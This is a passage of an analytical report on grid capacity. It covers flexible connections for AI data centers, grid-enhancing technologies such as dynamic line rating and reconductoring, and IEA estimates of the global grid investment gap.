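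Two of the sites could take the full 500 MW without overloading any lines. The other four had room for 154 to 326 MW of firm load, and for 7 to 35 hours a year the lines there couldn't carry the data center's full demand. All six sites were within about 125 miles of one another, so a regional average wouldn't have helped a developer much in choosing among them.

In addition to the cuts caused by line limits, Brancucci and colleagues estimate that a shortage of power plants would cause another 32 hours of cuts a year, in two or three events of up to about 16 hours each. The data centers would also have to secure new generating capacity for the firm part of their demand.

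Brancucci and colleagues find that flexible data centers could reach full power three to five years sooner. This result follows largely from their assumption that a standard connection takes two years and major upgrades take five to seven. Their estimate of how many hours a data center would have to cut its use is more informative because it comes from the network model, but it applies mainly to one data center at a time. If a developer uses the spare capacity at one site, a second developer ten miles away may find much less.

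### What data centers have done in trials

A data center can draw less power from the grid by slowing its computing, moving work to another site or using its own power. Training an AI model is often the easiest work to slow because nobody is waiting for an immediate answer. Chatbot users expect quick replies, so a chatbot's operator would usually have to send their requests to another site.

Trabish (2026), in *Data centers are ready to negotiate flexibility for speed*, an article that Construction Dive also published, describes several trials of Emerald AI's software:

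- In a trial with the Arizona utility Salt River Project, the software reduced an AI workload's power use by 25% during a three-hour peak.
- In the United Kingdom, it cut an AI load by more than a third in under a minute while protecting critical work.
- In Oregon, it cut a data center's power by 20% in simulated weather emergencies.
- In another test, it moved work from Virginia to Illinois without reducing the quality of service.

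Emerald AI, which sells the software, announced some of these results itself, but there is other evidence. *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (2026) reports experiments in which AI clusters changed their power use over short and long periods while still running production workloads. Computing can fairly clearly be flexible, but as the table shows, it is uncertain whether it can be flexible enough.

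| Case | Deepest cut, as a share of demand | Longest cut |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona trial | 25% | 3 hours |
| Least constrained of Brancucci's four limited sites | 25% | 4 hours |
| Most constrained site | 65% | 16 hours |
| Most US regions with 50 GW of new load (Johnson) | More than 90% | Up to 8 hours |

The figures for the two sites cover only line limits. Slowing the computing would be enough at the less constrained site, but with no margin for error. At the other site, the data center would also need its own power.

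Moving work also requires idle chips at the receiving site. If a company's data center in Illinois is already busy, work moved from Virginia will displace something else. Only a company with more than one data center can spread the lost computing across sites.

EPRI, Nvidia, Emerald AI and their partners are planning a larger test in Manassas, Virginia, at a 96 MW data center they intended to open in late 2026. They designed it to be flexible from the start. It is still less than a fifth the size of the sites that Brancucci and colleagues modeled.

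### Does it pay to leave expensive chips idle?

A data center's computing brings in far more revenue than its electricity costs. Brancucci and colleagues put that revenue at $4 million to $12 million a year for each megawatt. At $8 million, that is about $900 an hour. If power costs $60 per MWh, a company that stops computing loses about $15 of revenue for every dollar it saves on electricity. Isaac Barrow of the utility Portland General Electric told Trabish that ordinary bill credits are too small to guarantee that AI data centers will cut their use.

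An earlier connection is a much bigger reward. In the substation example, the data center loses 6,750 MWh of computing a year, or about $6 million in revenue. Even if it shut down completely for all 90 hours, it would lose only about $16 million. In return, it can run 150 MW that would otherwise wait for an upgrade, and that capacity brings in about $1.2 billion a year. *Job-Level Workload Allocation for Data Centers Under Flexible Interconnections* (2026) argues that, in general, the trade is attractive only if cuts are cheap for the data center. The cuts in this example are cheap, though penalties for interrupting customers' work would add to the cost.

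The comparison is closer if the data center has to buy equipment to keep running. Brancucci and colleagues estimate that, for the two sites they studied in most detail, flexibility and new generating capacity would cost $1.2 billion to $1.4 billion over the life of the project. Connecting three years sooner would bring in $2.3 billion to $3.2 billion of extra earnings, and the investment would start to pay off if the data center connected about two years sooner. But they measure earnings before depreciation, which leaves out the cost of the chips and buildings. A company that opens three years sooner also has to buy its chips three years sooner, so the real gain is smaller.

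Once the upgrade is finished and the data center has a firm connection, its owner also has little reason to keep cutting its power use unless the contract or the tariff rewards it.

### Batteries, diesel and long cuts

A battery is the cleanest way to keep the chips running through a brief cut in grid power, but the longest cuts need far more energy than a typical battery holds. At the most constrained site in Brancucci's study, covering the longest cut would take 2,299 MWh. The cheapest mix of equipment for that site includes about 155 MW of four-hour batteries, which hold 620 MWh, about a quarter of that. Slower computing and gas generators have to cover the rest. Batteries also can't recharge from the grid while it is still at capacity, so two cuts close together can be as hard to cover as one long cut.

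Limits on the length and number of cuts would make the contract easier for the data center but less useful to the grid. *Shift or curtail?* (2026), which modeled data centers in PJM and South Korea, finds that realistic limits of this kind reduce the value of curtailment in both. In PJM, moving work between zones was more valuable, lowering the power system's costs by 6% in 2028 and 19% in 2038. In Korea, the value came from moving work to the middle of the day, when solar power is plentiful.

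Most data centers already have backup generators, usually diesel, and may run them when the operator asks for a cut unless told otherwise. This relieves the grid and keeps the computing going, but it exposes neighbors to exhaust. Although each site would run its generators for only a few hours, nearby data centers would all run theirs at the same time. Ten data centers like the one in the substation example could be producing 1,500 MW from diesel on the same hot afternoon.

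Norris and colleagues note that pollution concerns and regulations already limit the use of diesel backup generators. If regulators don't allow a data center to run them to cut its grid use, a data center that was counting on them can't cut as much as it planned. The plans in Brancucci's study keep the backup generators for power failures, which avoids this problem but requires the company to buy other equipment. Johnson and colleagues leave emissions from on-site power out of their results, so the effect of flexible connections on emissions could be worse than they report.

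They also found that a grid that serves more data centers without new power plants has to run its old coal and gas plants harder, which raises emissions. When the model could build new plants, the additional power emitted up to 24% less carbon per unit. Compared with building new plants, relying on existing ones raised wholesale prices by 4% with 75 GW of new load and by 28% with 150 GW. Flexible connections are useful while data centers wait for new lines and plants, but they are a poor substitute for building them.

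### What operators sign in 2026

There is no standard contract yet. Utilities, researchers and technology companies told Trabish in June 2026 that a standardized, binding agreement was the element still missing. *A Critical Review of Grid Integration Challenges and Flexibility Opportunities* (2026) concludes that flexible service may speed up connections only if the terms are explicit, including when the operator may order a cut, what data the site must send, what would trigger an upgrade and who would pay for it.

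The clearest US example is the non-firm service for large loads that FERC approved for SPP in June. According to Utility Dive, SPP can cut service to these customers when transmission lines are constrained or during emergencies. The approval doesn't show how often SPP will do so.

Texas regulators require one data center to cut its use rapidly during grid emergencies, Wilden (2026) reports in *Texas approves AI data center co-location next to wind farm*. Their order also limits its participation in demand response programs, which pay customers for reducing their use, perhaps to avoid paying it for cuts it already has to make. The terms are tougher in Denmark, where grid operators can disconnect a large load with a flexible contract, or order it to reduce its use, whenever the grid is constrained.

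The hardest point to settle is who controls the cuts. Silicon Valley Power, the city utility in Santa Clara, California, wants full control of the breaker that connects a data center to the grid in exchange for a faster and larger connection. Its chief operating officer, Chris Karwick, calls this "non-negotiable". Utilities have learned from earlier programs that they can't always rely on customers to cut their use voluntarily.

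Data center companies have good reasons to object. Opening the breaker takes the whole site off the grid at once, even if the operator needs only a 20% cut, and Anuja Ratnayake of EPRI says the sensitive hardware needs a more gradual reduction. Suddenly losing a very large data center can also disturb the grid, as the 1,500 MW drop in Northern Virginia showed in 2024. As a sensible compromise, the utility could request a cut through software and open the breaker only if the data center didn't respond in time. Karwick seems to have something similar in mind, since he describes the breaker as a "safety net."

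Emerald AI describes contracts in which the two sides agree in advance on the largest cut, the minimum notice, the number of cuts and how long each can last. The data center also sets a floor on its power use to protect critical work. If the substation in the example has only 50 MW to spare in the worst hour and the floor is 80 MW, the data center has to get the other 30 MW from its own supply.

The parties also have to decide whether the arrangement will end. EU law allows flexible connections until the operator reinforces the grid, or permanently where reinforcement wouldn't be efficient. A permanent contract may suit the data center in the example, since an upgrade would give it extra power for only 90 hours a year.

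## How much more power can existing lines carry?

A non-firm connection uses the hours when a line has spare capacity, but utilities can also raise the line's limit. Grid-enhancing technologies are equipment and software that let existing lines and transformers carry more power. Larger upgrades, such as reconductoring (putting higher-capacity wires on the existing towers) and voltage uprating (running a line at a higher voltage), can double a line's capacity. The IEA estimates that together these upgrades could make room for 450 to 700 GW of the advanced-stage projects waiting worldwide. Some of that capacity is unavailable in hot, still weather, so it is less useful to a data center than to a wind farm.

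### What limits a line

Current heats a wire, and the heat rises with the square of the current, so 10% more current produces 21% more heat. As the wire gets hotter, it expands and sags toward the trees and roads below. Ordinary aluminum wires with a steel core have to stay below about 93°C, according to *Utility Perspectives on Making Grid-Enhancing Technologies Work* (Okullo, Caspary and colleagues, 2025), which draws on discussions among utilities and system operators.

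Engineers convert the temperature limit into a maximum current, and then into a maximum power. Most high-voltage lines carry alternating current in three phases, meaning three sets of wires whose voltages peak one after another. The power is

P = √3 × V × I

where V is the voltage between two phases and I is the current in each. The √3 appears because the voltage from each phase to the ground is V/√3, and three phases together give 3 × V/√3 × I. A 380 kV line with a limit of 2,500 amperes can therefore carry about 1,650 megavolt-amperes (MVA). One MVA delivers 1 MW if the current and voltage rise and fall in step, and a little less if they don't.

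Heat usually sets the limit on short lines, but long lines often reach a voltage or stability limit first. Voltage drops along a heavily loaded line, and equipment at the far end needs it to stay within a narrow band. Stability means that the generators at the two ends keep turning in step. The most power a line can transfer before they fall out of step is roughly V²/X, where V is the voltage and X is the line's reactance, its magnetic opposition to alternating current. Reactance grows in proportion to length, so doubling the length halves this limit.

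The N-1 rule lowers the usable capacity further, to around 70% of the thermal rating in an example from the IEA.

### Ratings that follow the weather

Utilities have traditionally given each line a fixed rating that assumes hot weather with almost no wind. On most days the air cools the line more than this rating assumes, so the line could safely carry more power. With dynamic line rating, sensors or weather stations measure conditions along the line, and software recalculates the limit every few minutes. A 25% higher rating needs about 56% more cooling, which a moderate breeze can provide. But the most sheltered stretch sets the limit for the whole line.

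The IEA finds that lines with dynamic rating can typically carry 20% to 30% more than their fixed rating for around 90% of the year. The gain varies a lot from line to line. PPL Electric, a Pennsylvania utility, gained 15% to 17% on three lines, according to Okullo and colleagues. The utility spent less than $1 million and saved $64 million in congestion costs in the first year. Great River Energy, in Minnesota, gained an average of 43% on one line. National Grid, which owns the transmission network in England and Wales, reports an average of only 8%.

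Part of the difference comes from how cautious the old ratings were. Under a 2021 rule, FERC requires US transmission companies to adjust their short-term ratings for air temperature, which typically adds 5% to 10%. If a line's fixed rating is 1,000 MW, the adjusted rating is 1,050 to 1,100 MW, and a dynamic rating of 1,200 to 1,300 MW is only 9% to 24% higher than that. The IEA's global estimate for dynamic line rating, 165 to 230 GW, would fall to roughly 65 GW if every grid gained 8%, as in England and Wales, and the estimate shrank in proportion.

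Transformers can have dynamic ratings too, since they also overheat sooner in hot weather. The IEA estimates that they can safely be overloaded by around 10% on average, more in cold climates and less in warm ones.

Weather-dependent capacity suits wind farms. Suppose a 1,000 MW line out of a windy area is full and a developer adds a 250 MW wind farm. When the new turbines run at full power, the wind is usually cooling the line too, so the line can carry 1,250 MW. On a hot, still afternoon, its limit falls back to 1,000 MW, but the turbines produce little power in those conditions.

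Now suppose a similar line brings power into a town, and the new customer is a 250 MW data center. On the same hot, still afternoon, the data center needs its full 250 MW, the town's air conditioners are running, and the line can carry no more than its old rating. If the extra capacity is missing for 10% of the year, it is missing for 876 hours. During those hours, a data center with a non-firm connection would face cuts only when the line was also full, but in a place with hot summers it often will be. Dynamic rating is more useful to data centers where demand peaks on cold winter evenings.

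FERC made a similar judgment in Order No. 2023. It required operators to consider several advanced technologies when they study connection requests, but left out dynamic line rating because its benefits depend on favorable weather and so can't guarantee reliable service in every hour. Idaho National Laboratory's *Dynamic Line Rating (DLR)* recommends the technology for lines that reach their limits only a few hours a year, and cautions that it doesn't replace needed grid upgrades.

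### Moving power onto emptier lines

Power divides among all the parallel routes between two places, with more of it taking the routes with lower reactance. One line can therefore reach its limit while a parallel line still has plenty of spare capacity.

Suppose a strong line can carry 700 MW and a weak one beside it can carry 100 MW, and the weak line takes one-fifth of the total flow. The weak line reaches its limit when the pair carries 500 MW, with only 400 MW on the strong line. If the operator opens the weak line's circuit breakers, the strong line can carry 700 MW by itself. Topology optimization software finds switching actions like this. Alternatively, the operator could install power flow controllers, electronic devices that raise the weak line's effective reactance, so that it takes only one-eighth of the flow. The pair could then carry 800 MW.

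Neither method raises the limit on any individual line. Real gains are smaller than in the example, which ignores the N-1 rule, because opening a line removes a backup. The IEA puts the gains at 5% to 15% for topology optimization and 10% to 20% for power flow control. But switching costs very little. Okullo and colleagues report that the Midcontinent Independent System Operator, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, saved at least $24 million in 2024 by reconfiguring its network.

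The best-documented use of power flow control is in northern England, where power flowing to cities in the south overloads some lines while others have spare capacity. According to Smart Wires' *National Grid* (2024), a case study by the manufacturer, devices at three substations added 1.5 GW of capacity, and an expansion in 2022–23 added another 500 MW. National Grid, the network owner, supports that total in its *Innovation Annual Summary 2025/26*, which credits flow controllers and dynamic line rating with 2 GW of extra north-south flow and £221 million of savings for consumers over three years. Dynamic rating saved only £21 million over five years, so the flow controllers must account for most of the savings. The 2 GW may overstate how much more power can travel all the way south, because it covers three boundaries on the network and the same power can cross more than one.

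Colombia has used the devices on a larger scale relative to its grid. Smart Wires (2024) reports that they have added more than 1.2 GW of firm capacity since a pilot in 2021, which the IEA equates to almost 12% of the country's peak demand. One project in the Atlántico region used 21 devices on five circuits to add about 300 MW, according to Smart Wires' *ISA Energía* (2024). Another, in La Guajira, has provided 300 MW since 2023. In 2026 its owner moved 15 of the devices to a different line, according to an updated case study, Smart Wires' *ISA Energía* (2023). A utility can't move a new line if demand appears elsewhere. The figures for these capacity gains all come from the manufacturer, and they measure added network capacity rather than connected projects.

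### Batteries in place of empty lines

A battery can take over some of the reserve that the N-1 rule requires on lines. Suppose two parallel lines can carry 1,000 MW each, so the operator limits their total flow to 1,000 MW. With a 250 MW battery at each end, the operator could allow 1,250 MW. If one line failed, the other could briefly carry all 1,250 MW, because a wire takes minutes to overheat. The battery at the receiving end would then discharge while the one at the sending end charged, bringing the flow down to 1,000 MW. The batteries only have to run until the operator has changed the output of power plants on both sides.

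The IEA calls this "storage as a transmission asset" and gives an operating example from Australia. The 300 MW Victorian Big Battery lets the existing connection between Victoria and New South Wales carry 250 MW more at peak times in summer.

The agency's other example, Germany's Grid Booster, has no measured results because it isn't running yet. When the supplier won the contract for the 250 MW, one-hour battery at Kupferzell, in the southwest, the target start date was 2025, according to Energy-Storage.news' *Fluence building 250MW ‘Grid Booster’ battery storage system for German TSO TransnetBW*. The IEA expected it to start in 2026, but the German grid development plan now gives 2027, according to Netzentwicklungsplan Strom's *Netzbooster Pilotanlage Kupferzell* (2026). Permitting doesn't explain the latest delay, because TransnetBW (2024), the transmission company that owns the project,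 received the permit on March 20, 2024, earlier than the IEA's date of 2025.

TenneT, which also operates part of the German grid, is planning two 100 MW batteries, one in the far north and one in Bavaria. They were due in 2027 in an earlier draft of the plan (Netzentwicklungsplan Strom, *Netzbooster TenneT*) and are now due in 2029 (Netzentwicklungsplan Strom, *Pilotanlage Netzbooster TenneT*, 2026). Planners first identified the project in the 2019 plan, so it will have taken about ten years, compared with the IEA's lead time of two to three years. Pilots are slower than repeat projects, and TenneT has to test how the two batteries work together and with the grid's protection systems. Even so, the IEA's lead time looks optimistic for a country that hasn't built this kind of project before.

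### New wires and higher voltages

In the Netherlands, TenneT is replacing the wires on parts of its 380 kV grid to raise their limit from 2.5 to 4 kiloamperes (kA). That raises a circuit's rating by 60%, from about 1,650 to 2,630 MVA, as calculated with the three-phase formula. If the N-1 rule limits the operator to loading the circuit to 70%, the usable capacity rises from about 1,150 to 1,840 MVA. The extra 690 MVA could supply one of the giant AI sites the IEA tracks, which average 540 MW, if the substations could deliver it.

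In the old wires, a current of 4 kA would produce about two and a half times as much heat as 2.5 kA. The replacements therefore need lower resistance, a higher temperature limit or both. Okullo and colleagues report that most advanced conductors can run continuously at 150°C to 200°C. Some have a composite core that is light and expands little when heated, so the wire sags less and the old towers can usually hold it.

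TenneT has finished at least two of these projects, the lines from Krimpen aan den IJssel to Geertruidenberg (RVO, the Dutch government's enterprise agency, *Beter Benutten Bestaande 380 kV Krimpen aan den IJssel-Geertruidenberg*, 2024) and from Maasbracht to Eindhoven (Municipality of Leudal, *The existing high-voltage power line between Maasbracht and Eindhoven has been upgraded*). However, a stronger 380 kV line doesn't help a business whose local substation is full, which partly explains why many Dutch applicants are still waiting.

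Reconductoring avoids a full permitting procedure where the towers stay the same, but crews usually have to switch off the line while they work. Outages are expensive on busy routes, and National Grid estimates that avoiding one typically saves about £170,000 a day. But in 2016 American Electric Power rewired two 120-mile lines in Texas without switching them off and raised their capacity by 40%, according to Okullo and colleagues.

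The IEA considers around 20% of US transmission and distribution lines potential candidates for new wires, particularly those shorter than 50 miles. Heat usually limits how much power short lines can carry, and new wires raise that limit. They barely change a line's reactance, so they add little capacity where voltage or stability sets the limit, as is often the case on longer lines.

Voltage uprating eases all three limits. At a given current, power rises in proportion to voltage, so National Grid's plan to convert part of its network in central England from 275 kV to 400 kV would add 45% to the capacity of a line limited by heat. Where stability sets the limit, capacity rises with the square of the voltage, and the same change would add about 110%. Capacity rises in a similar way where voltage drop sets the limit, which is why Ireland's ESB Networks expects to quadruple the capacity of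 its local lines by moving them from 10 kV to 20 kV. The IEA's estimate that voltage uprating adds 100% to 200% is too high for a line limited by heat, unless the voltage at least doubles or the line also gets new wires.

Raising a line's voltage requires longer insulators and more clearance, so utilities often have to replace towers, transformers and switching equipment. The work costs more than any other upgrade in the IEA's comparison but less than a new line. Statnett, the Norwegian transmission operator, could save more than $1 billion by converting lines from 300 kV to 420 kV instead of building new ones.

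### Why the gains don't add up

The table combines the IEA's comparison of the technologies with its separate estimates of what each could add worldwide. Firmness is how reliably the extra capacity is available under different operating conditions.

| Technology | What it relaxes | Gain where used | Firmness | Lead time | Global estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic line rating | Heat and sag | 20–30% | Low | 1–2 years | 165–230 GW |
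| Dynamic transformer rating | Heat in transformers | 5–15% | Low | 1–2 years | 75–115 GW |
| Topology optimization | Uneven flows | 5–15% | Medium | 1–2 years | 75–120 GW |
| Power flow control | Uneven flows | 10–20% | Medium | 2–3 years | 165–260 GW |
| Storage as a transmission asset | N-1 reserve | 30–40% | Medium | 2–3 years | 95–140 GW |
| Reconductoring | Heat and sag | 50–100% | High | 3–4 years | 255–320 GW |
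| Voltage uprating | Heat, voltage and stability | 100–200% | High | 4–7 years | 360–460 GW |
| All combined | – | – | – | – | 450–700 GW |

The separate estimates add up to 1,190 to 1,645 GW, but the combined figure is only about 40% of that, because several technologies often relieve the same bottleneck. For example, power might flow through a 1,000 MW line and then a 1,200 MW transformer. Dynamic rating could raise the line's limit to 1,250 MW, and new wires could raise it to 2,000 MW. Either upgrade, or both together, would add only 200 MW, because the transformer then becomes the limit. Adding the two separate gains would give 400 MW.

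Some technologies add more capacity together than the sum of what each adds alone. On the pair of lines in the earlier example, a 20% higher dynamic rating alone would add 100 MW, and power flow control alone would add 300 MW. Together they would add 460 MW, because the flow controllers let the operator use the higher rating on both lines. The IEA's total implies that overlaps are far more common than cases like this.

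The combined figure also covers technologies with very different lead times. Reconductoring and voltage uprating, which make up about half of the sum of the separate estimates, take three to seven years. The three technologies that take one to two years add up to 315 to 465 GW before accounting for overlap, and more than half of that depends on the weather. A data center that needs firm power by 2028 can therefore expect much less help than the combined figure would imply.

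### What the estimate leaves out

The IEA based its estimate on gains reported in published case studies. As with its estimate for non-firm connections, it didn't check substations, voltage or short-circuit limits, any of which can cancel a gain at a particular site. TenneT's circuits, for example, can carry 4 kA only if the switches and other equipment at both ends can too.

*Electricity transmission in Colombia* (Sáenz Tovar and Vega-Araújo, 2026) reports that 90% of the country's substations will run out of short-circuit capacity within five years. New power plants add to the current that circuit breakers must interrupt in a fault, and moving power between lines doesn't increase the current the breakers can interrupt. Less than 5% of Colombia's transmission capacity is still available, even after the flow controllers added more than 1.2 GW. A data center adds little fault current unless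 it runs its own generators in parallel with the grid, so the short-circuit limit mainly delays the power plants that would supply it.

The IEA also had to convert extra capacity on lines into capacity for projects. If power from a 500 MW solar farm has to cross three full lines to reach customers, the utility must find an extra 500 MW on each line, or 1,500 MW of line capacity for 500 MW of connected projects.

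The US Department of Energy estimated how much more peak demand the existing US grid could serve, a measure closer to what data centers need. According to Okullo and colleagues, it found that individual technologies could add 20 to 100 GW, and combinations could add more. The IEA's forecast of US data center growth to 2030 is equivalent to 24 GW of constant demand, which is slightly more than the lower end of that range and about a quarter of the upper end.

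### Why utilities are slow to adopt them

Most of these technologies have been on sale for years. The IEA attributes the slow spread of dynamic line rating mainly to cautious operators and a lack of regulatory incentives, not to technical problems. Operators are cautious because setting a line's limit too high can cause a blackout, while the congestion costs added by setting it too low go unnoticed by most customers.

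Planners told Okullo and colleagues that technologies that depend on the weather or on active control are hard to include in long-term studies. Those studies usually test a few fixed snapshots, such as a summer peak ten years from now, and reliability standards call for conservative assumptions. A planner who assumes a breeze on that day may leave the grid short of capacity, but one who assumes still air gets no benefit from dynamic rating. This is a good reason not to rely on dynamic rating to supply a data center in 2035, but a weak reason to avoid it in daily operation, when the operator can see the weather and lower the limit.

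Advanced conductors are easier to plan for because their capacity is fixed. Over 70% of US utilities have used them at least to a limited extent, according to the IEA. But planners worry about how the newer types will age over 20 or 30 years, and manufacturers don't yet have a common set of independent tests. Utilities also need staff who can run the new software, which has to work with their control rooms and meet cybersecurity rules. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *Unlocking Transmission Efficiency Through Grid Enhancement Solutions* also cites poor data access as a barrier, along with business models that give utilities little reason to choose the cheaper option.

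Deployment is picking up in 2026. Slides from the Energy Systems Integration Group (2026) list dynamic line ratings that Entergy introduced in Texas, Louisiana and Arkansas in January, and flow controllers at Pacific Gas and Electric that add more than 100 MW. National Grid, which has been testing and expanding dynamic rating for eight years, has signed a five-year contract to extend it to 39 circuits and more than 900 km of its network, with most of the work due by 2028. Drones will attach some of the sensors to live lines, so crews won't have to wait for an outage. The 900 km is about an eighth of the company's overhead lines, near the top of the 5% to 15% of the grid where the IEA sees potential for dynamic rating.

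## How large is the gap in grid investment?

In February 2026, the gap appeared to be $200 billion a year, with current grid spending at $400 billion and $600 billion needed in 2030. By May, the IEA expected spending to reach about $550 billion in 2026, which would reduce the gap to $50 billion. Grids did not improve nearly as fast as this change suggests, because the February spending figure was out of date and some of the extra money is paying higher prices for the same equipment.

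### What the $600 billion is for

The $600 billion is an annual figure for 2030. If spending rose to that level in equal steps from $400 billion in 2025, it would be $440 billion in 2026 and $480 billion in 2027, and would total $2.6 trillion from 2026 to 2030. If it stayed at $400 billion a year, the total would be $2 trillion. The difference over the five years is also $600 billion, which is easy to confuse with the annual figure.

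The IEA gave a similar figure in 2023, when it said that grid investment had to rise from about $300 billion to more than $600 billion a year by 2030. That estimate assumed that countries would meet their national climate targets, while the February 2026 estimate is based on the electricity demand that the IEA expects. Because the two estimates rest on different assumptions, their similarity doesn't confirm either of them.

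The 2023 estimate also uses older prices. If general prices have risen by 10% since then, $600 billion at the time is equivalent to $660 billion now.

### Why the figure jumped from $400 billion to $550 billion

| IEA publication | Recent spending | Future spending |
|---|---|---|
| Grids report, 2023 | About $300 billion a year | More than $600 billion by 2030, to meet climate targets |
| *World Energy Investment*, June 2025 | $390 billion in 2024 | More than $400 billion expected in 2025 |
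| *Electricity 2026*, February 2026 | $400 billion "today" | About $600 billion by 2030, to meet forecast demand |
| *World Energy Investment*, May 2026 | Nearly $450 billion in 2025 | About $550 billion in 2026, and 30% to 70% more than that by 2035 |

The February report's figure for current grid investment matches what the IEA had expected for 2025 the previous June (Trend, 2025). Actual spending was higher. The IEA's *World Energy Investment 2026* (2026) reports that grid investment rose by $45 billion, or 11%, in 2025 to nearly $450 billion.

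Those numbers imply that the world spent about $405 billion in 2024, $15 billion more than the IEA had reported a year earlier. The new edition uses constant 2025 dollars, and a year of general inflation at 2% to 3% would explain $8 billion to $12 billion of the difference. Better data or different exchange rates could explain the rest.

Of the rise from the old 2024 figure of $390 billion to $550 billion, about $15 billion (less than a tenth) comes from revisions or the change of price basis, about $45 billion from growth in 2025 and about $100 billion from growth in 2026.

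The growth in 2026 is the largest part and the least certain, because the IEA estimated it in May of that year. The agency's figures also differ slightly. *Impacts of Middle East conflict set to reshape energy investment plans* (IEA, 2026), the announcement of the report, puts 2026 spending at nearly $550 billion after a rise of nearly 20%, which implies about $460 billion for 2025. The report's grids chapter gives growth of 17% from nearly $450 billion, or about $525 billion.

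Some of the growth may also be spending moved forward from later years. China's State Grid Corporation, which runs most of the country's network, has brought forward projects scheduled for 2027 and 2028 and has an approved budget of $100 billion for 2026.

### What the need in 2030 looks like now

The IEA measured the 50% increase from $400 billion, which gives $600 billion in 2030. Most of that increase has already happened, so it would be wrong to add 50% to the 2026 level, which would give about $825 billion. The $600 billion does need a small correction because the IEA raised its figure for 2024 by about 4%. Raising the 2030 figure by the same proportion gives about $625 billion.

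The IEA's May report describes grid investment as still "below requirements" but gives no new requirement for 2030. In all of the agency's scenarios, grid investment rises by about 30% to 70% from the 2026 level by 2035, to between $715 billion and $935 billion. If spending rose in a straight line, it would reach $620 billion to $720 billion in 2030. That would leave a gap of $70 billion to $170 billion a year, compared with $200 billion in February. This is only an interpolation, but the low end of the gap is close to the corrected February figure.

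*European Union Grid Investment Could Reach $120 Billion Annually* (Kizhakedath, 2026) reports that EU grid investment averages $120 billion a year through 2040 in the Accelerated Response Case of the IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2026*, published on November 19. That is more than twice the average of the previous 15 years. In that scenario, electricity's share of the energy that EU consumers use rises from about 24% to 46%, the level the European Commission has proposed for 2040. Like the 2023 estimate, the $120 billion is the cost of reaching a policy goal, so it can't be added to a forecast based on expected demand. The article doesn't give a world total for 2030.

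The need could also turn out smaller. The IEA estimates that using digital technologies to extend the life of equipment and make fuller use of it could defer $1.8 trillion of grid investment worldwide by 2050. Spread evenly from 2027, that is $75 billion a year, about as much as the low estimate of the remaining gap. Much of the saving would come before 2030 only if utilities adopted the technologies soon, and some of the deferred work would still have to be done later.

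### How much grid the money buys

Constant dollars remove general inflation, but grid equipment prices have been rising faster. If equipment makes up 40% of the cost of grid projects and its price doubles while other costs stay the same, a $100 million project would cost $140 million, and $550 billion would buy only as much as $393 billion did before. The world would then get slightly less new grid in 2026 than it got for $405 billion in 2024.

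However, equipment prices would have to rise extremely fast to cancel out the whole increase in spending, which is about 36% from 2024 to 2026. If equipment is 40% of costs, its price would have to rise by 90% in those two years, on top of general inflation. A 30% rise would add 12% to the cost of a project, and the world would still build 21% more new grid than in 2024. If labor and other costs also rose by 10%, the gain would be 15%.

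These percentages are illustrative. The IEA says it can't confidently attribute all of the increase to more infrastructure, but it doesn't say how much comes from prices. It cites data from the United States and Europe showing that grid costs have risen faster than inflation, and lists expensive materials, skilled labor shortages and more complex projects among the causes.

Higher prices raise the investment needed as well as the spending, because the $600 billion is the cost of a certain amount of equipment and work. If costs rise by 12%, the same equipment and work cost $672 billion. The gap in dollars could then grow even if utilities built more each year.

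In 2023 the IEA calculated that meeting national climate and energy goals would take more than 80 million km of new or refurbished lines by 2040, or about 4.7 million km a year. The total is as much as the entire existing grid. The length of line completed each year would be a better measure of progress than spending, though it would leave out transformers and substations.

### Grid spending per dollar of generation

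Another way to judge whether grid spending is adequate is to compare it with spending on generation. In 2016, the world spent about 60 cents on grids for every dollar it spent on generation. By the time of the IEA's 2025 report, this had fallen below 40 cents, according to Trend.

The ratio of grid spending to generation spending has since recovered. The IEA expects $665 billion of investment in renewable power in 2026, which is 70% of all spending on generation. This implies a total of about $950 billion for generation, so the $550 billion for grids is about 58 cents per dollar spent on generation. A similar calculation for 2025, based on total power sector investment of $1.5 trillion, gives about 46 cents. The IEA calls the shift a "welcome rebalancing".

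But 58 cents of grid spending per dollar of generation doesn't restore the balance of 2016, because a dollar now buys far more generation. In 2015, 1 GW of solar panels cost about $3 billion, so 60 cents per dollar meant $1.8 billion of grid spending. In 2025, 1 GW cost about $0.7 billion, so 58 cents per dollar meant $0.4 billion. The grid that a solar farm needs has not become cheaper in the same way, since a gigawatt of solar still needs a gigawatt of line capacity when the sun is strong.

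The comparison exaggerates the decline somewhat, because grids also serve customers and other kinds of power plants, whose costs haven't fallen as much. Still, a falling solar price can improve the ratio even if no one builds new lines, so the ratio doesn't reliably show whether grids are catching up.

The ratio of grid to generation spending also doesn't measure the backlog. If the world spends $900 billion a year on generation, the difference between spending 40 and 60 cents on grids for each of those dollars is $180 billion a year. Returning to the old ratio stops that shortfall from growing, but doesn't build the lines that utilities put off in earlier years.

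### Who spends the money

China, the United States and Europe accounted for more than two-thirds of the growth in grid investment from 2023 to 2025. Total growth over those two years was roughly $78 billion, so all other countries together added at most about $26 billion.

The table compares where demand is growing with where money is being spent. The spending figures are for different years, and the figure for developing economies other than China covers power plants and batteries as well as grids.

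| Region | Share of world demand growth, 2026–2030 | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| China | Nearly 50% | About 20% of grid investment in 2024 |
| Other emerging and developing economies | About 30% | About 20% of power sector investment in 2026 |
| Advanced economies | About 20% | Most of the rest |

China probably still accounts for about a fifth of world grid investment, or slightly more. State Grid's $100 billion budget alone would be 18% of the 2026 world total, and another company runs the grid in the south of the country.

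If the developing economies' share of grid spending is similar to their share of power spending, advanced economies account for about 60% of the world's grid investment but only 20% of its demand growth. The higher spending may be justified, because their networks are older, their labor costs more, and even where demand is flat they need new lines to connect the wind and solar farms that replace existing plants. European utilities also put an estimated 25% to 40% of their capital spending into modernizing their grids and protecting them from storms, floods and other disruptions. This work helps keep the power supply reliable, but much of it adds no capacity for projects in the queue.

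Network companies, rather than public budgets, fund most European grid investment, and they recover the money from their customers. The IEA reports that the European Commission plans to allocate $565 million to network expansion under its Grids Package, less than 0.5% of the $120 billion the EU would spend each year in the Accelerated Response Case. Regulators therefore influence grid investment more than public subsidies do. In Britain, for example, the regulator Ofgem has approved $13.6 billion for the transmission network.

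Grid spending in the poorest countries could rise a lot without changing the world total much. The IEA estimates that bringing electricity to everyone by 2035 would cost $250 billion over the next decade, with just over 55% of it going to grids. The grid share is about $14 billion a year, or 2.5% of the world's grid investment in 2026.

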